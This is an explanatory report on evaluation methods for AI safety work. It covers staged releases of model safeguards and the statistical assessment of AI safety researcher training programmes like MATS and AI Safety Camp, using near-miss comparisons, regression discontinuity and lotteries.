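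Evaluators should also measure capability in every version of the model. A fall in hacking skill is less impressive if general programming skill fell by as much, and a fall in completed harmful tasks means little if the model can no longer complete harmless ones. For dangerous knowledge, the ideal result is a large loss on the dangerous subject and little loss elsewhere, as AISI found for data filtering. For behaviour such as deception, capability should stay about the same, so that the change reflects the model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

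None of these tests includes real users, so the last step is a staged release. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its accounts for a month, then compare complaints, refusals of harmless requests and confirmed misuse between the two halves before extending it to everyone. It should randomise accounts rather than individual messages, because someone whose first request fails may try again and encounter both versions. This comparison would not detect misuse that moved to another company's model.

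Such a trial has to be large, because misuse is rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 carries out a successful scam and the new safeguard prevents half of these scams. With a million accounts in each group, the company would expect about 100 scams without the safeguard and 50 with it, a difference of about four standard errors. With 10,000 accounts in each group, it would expect an average of 1 scam without the safeguard and 0.5 with it, too few to tell whether the safeguard works.

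For risks such as biological weapons, where no group can go without safeguards, a company could instead compare a new safeguard with the existing one, or run the new one without letting it block anything and record what it would have blocked. With this silent run, the company can count the harmless requests the safeguard would refuse, but can't learn how attackers would respond to a refusal.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't run a staged release, because it no longer controls who uses which version. It can run one beforehand if it first offers the model only through its own services, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot had announced it would publish the weights within 12 days, which would leave little time to run a trial and act on the results.

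## Evaluating programmes that train AI safety researchers

Some safety interventions train people instead of models. Fellowships, boot camps and courses, most shorter than six months, prepare people to work on AI safety. These are job training programmes and, as an employment agency would, they usually report the share of participants who later work in the field. Evaluators can't observe the same person both with and without the training, so they again have to estimate the counterfactual from other people.

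### What the programmes publish

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited what 17 of these programmes had published about their results. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them, used AI to find the figures and then checked each one against the original page.

| What a programme could publish | Programmes that did, out of 17 |
|---|---|
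| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

Funders have put at least $70 million into programmes that train AI safety researchers. Some of the highest success rates appear in advertising. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship gives a figure of 70% in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term. All of these are gross outcomes, which include any graduates who would have found such work anyway. Some programmes do not mention a counterfactual, and those that do rely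 on participants' guesses, which are a weak guide to what would have happened without the programme.

Better evidence may exist in private. Ryan Kidd of MATS, one of the largest fellowships, replied that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Outsiders can't tell whether those investigations included a comparison group. The audit also prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, to publish an assessment it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, but it has no comparison group, which ML4Good aims to add for its next cohort.

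### MATS and AI Safety Camp

MATS pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either for an organisation or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were.

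By coincidence, 78% also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the figure hard to interpret. If half of these people meant a 20% chance and the other half a 70% chance, the expected share of publications due to MATS would be 35%.

In the survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people. That is plausible, but alumni might also have been willing to work unpaid because they expected the programme to help them a great deal.

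MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. In its working analysis, MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one candidate beat another. In a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS describes its understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be" and asks for someone who will estimate counterfactual impact.

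AI Safety Camp, whose participants work in small teams on a research project, is the only programme in the audit that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research traced 101 participants from three camps for its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. It found 21 who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting work from the camp itself. After examining their backgrounds, it judged that the camp had plausibly redirected eight careers, or 7.9% of those traced. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If none of the non-respondents would have agreed, the share falls to four of 249 participants, or 1.6%.

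Arb settled on a rate of 5–10%. With about 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, Arb's middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000 per new researcher. If the rate were 1.6%, each new researcher would cost about $37,000 to $187,000. Even if causation were certain, eight people out of 101 is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

Arb acknowledges that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who may not have needed it. Following rejected applicants would help test this. If 15 of 100 similar applicants had also gone from no publications to at least one, the camp would account for about six of the 21 cases. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, also disclose that Arb's directors are alumni of the camp and that its organisers were invited to comment before publication.

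### When a placement adds to the field

According to Thomas-Walters, a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good for the post.

Suppose 70 of 100 fellows find posts, compared with 50 of 100 near-misses, the applicants who only just failed to get in. If the near-misses show how the fellows would have done without the programme, it produced 20 extra placements. If employers could have filled half of those 20 posts equally well, the field gained ten people:

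additions = fellows × (share of fellows placed − share of near-misses placed) × share of posts that employers could not have filled as well

= 100 × (0.70 − 0.50) × 0.50 = 10.

If the programme costs $50,000 per fellow, it costs about $71,000 per placement but $500,000 per addition.

The second condition concerns displacement, which wiped out most of the apparent gains in the French job search experiment. None of the 17 programmes has published evidence on it. Thomas-Walters found one organisation that came close, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. Those employers might still have had other good candidates. MATS has interviewed organisations that hire AI safety researchers, but describes the result as a summary of impressions, not a quantitative study.

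For junior researchers, the share of posts that employers could have filled anyway may well be more than half. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who thinks the field mainly lacks senior mentors, grantmakers and experienced managers. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. If employers could have filled 90% of the posts equally well, the programme in the example would add only two people per 100 fellows.

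Founders are a possible exception, because they create jobs for others. According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. An evaluator would still need to ask whether someone else would have founded a similar organisation, and whether the startup's funders would otherwise have supported other safety work.

Employers could provide some of the missing evidence. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they fill a job, who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Their answers would still be guesses, but about a choice they had just made between real candidates.

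### Regression discontinuity

Near-misses are a much better comparison group than all rejected applicants, but they probably still have slightly weaker prospects than the people who got in. A regression discontinuity design corrects for this using the scores that determined admission:

1. Collect the scores that applicants received before the decision, and identify the cutoff for admission.
2. Record the same outcome for everyone near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters suggests whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
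3. On each side of the cutoff, fit a line that shows how the outcome changes with the score.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff. The gap between them is the estimated effect of admission.

Suppose the cutoff is 70 points, and the 70% and 50% in the earlier example are the placement rates of applicants who scored 70–75 and 65–70. On both sides of the cutoff, the placement rate rises by 2 percentage points for each extra point scored. The average scores are 72.5 and 67.5, so each line must be extended by 2.5 points to reach the cutoff, where the upper line gives 65% and the lower one 55%. The effect is therefore 10 percentage points, and the other 10 points of the difference exist because the fellows were stronger applicants. With this estimate, the field gains five people per 100 fellows instead of ten.

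The design assumes that, without the programme, outcomes would change smoothly around the cutoff. This assumption fails if staff raise the scores of favoured applicants just enough to let them in. Warning signs include an unusually large number of scores just above the cutoff and a failed placebo test, such as a jump at the cutoff in applicants' publications from before they applied. The same method works for a programme that admits everyone above a fixed standard, so the cutoff doesn't have to be arbitrary.

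Some people who get an offer decline it, and some who miss the cutoff get in later. Evaluators can adjust for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in participation, much as they convert the effect of access to AI into the effect of using it. If participation rises from 5% just below the cutoff to 85% just above it, a 10-point jump in outcomes implies an effect of 12.5 points (10 / 0.80) on people whose participation depended on the cutoff.

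The estimate applies only to people near the cutoff. It can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 fellows instead of 60, but it is weak evidence of the programme's effect on the strongest applicants.

### Why programmes would have to pool their data

Cohorts are small. The audit lists 12 to 16 people for LASR Labs, 30 for the training programme ARENA and 60 for MATS, which has since grown to about 120. With ten people on each side of the cutoff and a placement rate near 50%, even a simple comparison has a minimum detectable effect of 63 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 20 points takes about 100 people on each side.

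Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it compares two fitted lines at the cutoff, where each line ends and is least certain. If scores are spread evenly, the estimate at the end of a line has four times the variance of the group's average. Detecting a 20-point effect then takes about 400 people on each side of the cutoff, and a 10-point effect about 1,600.

Programmes could reach these numbers by pooling their data. Evaluators would subtract each cohort's cutoff from its scores, so that zero marks the cutoff in every cohort. If each of the 17 programmes ran two cohorts a year, and each cohort supplied 12 people on each side of the cutoff, the pool would have about 400 people on each side after one year and 1,600 after four. It would grow faster if programmes expanded, as MATS is doing by moving to three cohorts a year. But the result would be an average across programmes,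 so it wouldn't show which of them worked.

Many people apply to several programmes, so someone narrowly rejected by one may become a fellow at another. Comparing a programme's fellows with the applicants it narrowly rejected then measures what the programme adds beyond the alternatives. That is useful for deciding whether to fund that programme, but it could greatly understate what the programmes achieve together.

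Finding the right cutoff can be difficult too. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes how the programme chose fellows for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied, and individual mentors reviewed and ranked roughly 600 of them. In the empirical research track, a combined score largely decided who reached mentor review. MATS then made about 120 offers.

The combined score doesn't suit this design because it determined who reached the mentors, not who got a place. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way, so applicants just above the cutoff for reaching the mentors missed out on the fellowship, as did those just below it. Comparing these two groups can't show the fellowship's effect. The score had no clear cutoff for offers either. According to MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, 19% of the lowest-scoring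 tenth at the mentor stage got offers, compared with 38% of the highest-scoring tenth.

The useful cutoffs are in the mentors' own lists, between the last person offered a place and the next in line. With about 100 mentors and 120 places, each list provides very few people to compare, so evaluators would have to combine the lists by rank.

### Evidence from research grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, combined ranks in this way to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. Every winner had a higher score than every non-winner in the same competition. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked non-winners, pooling the results of many competitions.

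| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the near-misses. The chance of winning a mid-career grant didn't differ significantly between any other pair of neighbouring ranks, which makes it unlikely that the winners were simply better researchers.

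But publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff, so the grant advanced people's careers without measurably increasing their research output. An AI safety fellowship could do the same if employers value it on a CV, and an evaluation that counted only jobs would not show whether research output had increased. The later grants and professorships were also limited in number, so some of those that went to the winners would probably otherwise have gone to other researchers.

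Part of the effect came from near-misses giving up. Only 40% of them applied for a mid-career grant, and a quarter of those applicants won one. If near-misses had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. Programmes could therefore help strong rejected applicants cheaply by telling them how close they came and encouraging them to reapply.

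The size of the career effect may not carry over to other settings. The Research on Research Institute's *Matthew* project repeated the analysis with data from several funders. Among applicants near the threshold, 20% of those who were funded and 18% of those who were not later won another grant. Most of these funders had no strict cutoff, so the comparison is less reliable than the Dutch one.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared winners of UK Medical Research Council awards with unsuccessful finalists, using weights to make the groups similar. Winners later had more research income but no overall advantage in publications or citations, although women who won were cited more than women who didn't.

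Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. An evaluator of AI safety programmes should keep such applicants in the comparison group, because finding another programme is one possible result of being rejected. Excluding them would leave the less successful of the narrowly rejected applicants and make the programme look better than it is.

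### Lotteries for places

A programme could instead choose 200 applicants it would be happy to admit and draw lots for 100 places. The lottery losers would be a true control group, so evaluators wouldn't need to fit lines or assume that outcomes change smoothly. With 100 people in each group, the lottery would have a good chance of detecting a 20-point effect, whereas regression discontinuity would need about 400 people on each side of the cutoff. The result would also apply to everyone in the draw, including the strongest applicants if they took part.

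The drawback of a lottery is that the programme would turn away some people it would have ranked highly. How much this matters depends on how well rankings predict performance. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. MATS describes precise ranking within the top fifth as "largely guesswork". These figures cover only people who got in, so applications probably predict performance better across all applicants. But a lottery would also be limited to strong applicants.

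To avoid losing its best applicants, a programme could admit the top 80 outright and draw lots among the next 40 for the other 20 places. The trial would have only 20 people in each group, so it would need many rounds to produce a useful answer. It also would not measure the programme's effect on the top 80.

### Objections from the programmes

Kidd argues that lotteries wouldn't work for MATS because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors might leave if they lost that choice. He also thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away, so a weaker cohort could do lasting harm. He adds that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to randomising places, but a retrospective study avoids them because it leaves admissions unchanged and uses past cohorts, whose results are already available.

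Thomas-Walters points out that the programmes already have the application scores and that many career outcomes are public. But applicants supplied their data for a different purpose, so programmes would need new consent or a documented legal justification, and should remove names before analysis.

Relying on public profiles can also introduce bias. Suppose half of the fellows and half of the near-misses work in AI safety, but researchers find 95% of the fellows who do and only 80% of the near-misses who do. The programme would appear to raise employment in AI safety by 7.5 percentage points even if it had no effect. The people who look up careers should therefore search equally hard for everyone and, where possible, not know who was admitted. Registering the analysis plan publicly beforehand would make it harder for a programme to run the analysis privately and publish the result only if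 it is flattering.

An evaluation also needs to follow everyone for the same length of time. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 26 of 42 alumni from one older cohort had published, and 12 of 87 from a recent one. The older cohort had had about two years to publish and the recent one about six months, so the difference is not evidence that the programme got worse.

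Kidd says MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. A study that checks employment only once could miss this effect completely. If fellows start work after six months and narrowly rejected applicants start after 15, everyone is employed at 18 months, but each fellow has worked nine months longer, which adds up to 75 extra years of work for 100 fellows. A retrospective study can measure this by counting the months each person spent in the field, though the gain is smaller if employers would have filled the posts with other people in the meantime.

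A harder problem is that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's value. Someone who has selected participants for ML4Good estimates that the best three in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A cutoff design would almost never include those top participants. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the biggest difference to applicants near the cutoff.

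Both could be right, because a programme can change a marginal researcher's chances of joining the field more and still add more value through an exceptional one. Suppose an exceptional researcher is worth 100 units to the field and the programme raises their chance of joining from 90% to 95%. The expected gain is 5 units. For a marginal researcher worth 5 units, raising the chance from 40% to 60% is four times as large a change, but the expected gain is only 1 unit.

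A lottery that included the best applicants could estimate the effect on them, but exceptional successes are so rare that the estimate would be very imprecise. Detailed case studies may be more useful. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, has said that the safety organisation Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. An evaluator could check this by asking the other founders and early funders what they had planned before MATS was involved.

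Programmes may also help employers by screening applicants, even if fellows learn nothing. A near-miss comparison can show whether fellows get more jobs, but not whether employers saved time or chose better people. Evaluators would have to ask employers what an equally good search would have cost. This benefit doesn't depend on any fellow being new to the field, so programmes should report it separately from additions to the field.

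No study of careers can show whether the fellows' work makes AI safer. Kidd notes that reductions in existential risk can't be observed directly in the near term, and that researchers disagree even about whether training models on human feedback, a standard method, has been good for safety. The placement rates that programmes already publish have the same limitation.
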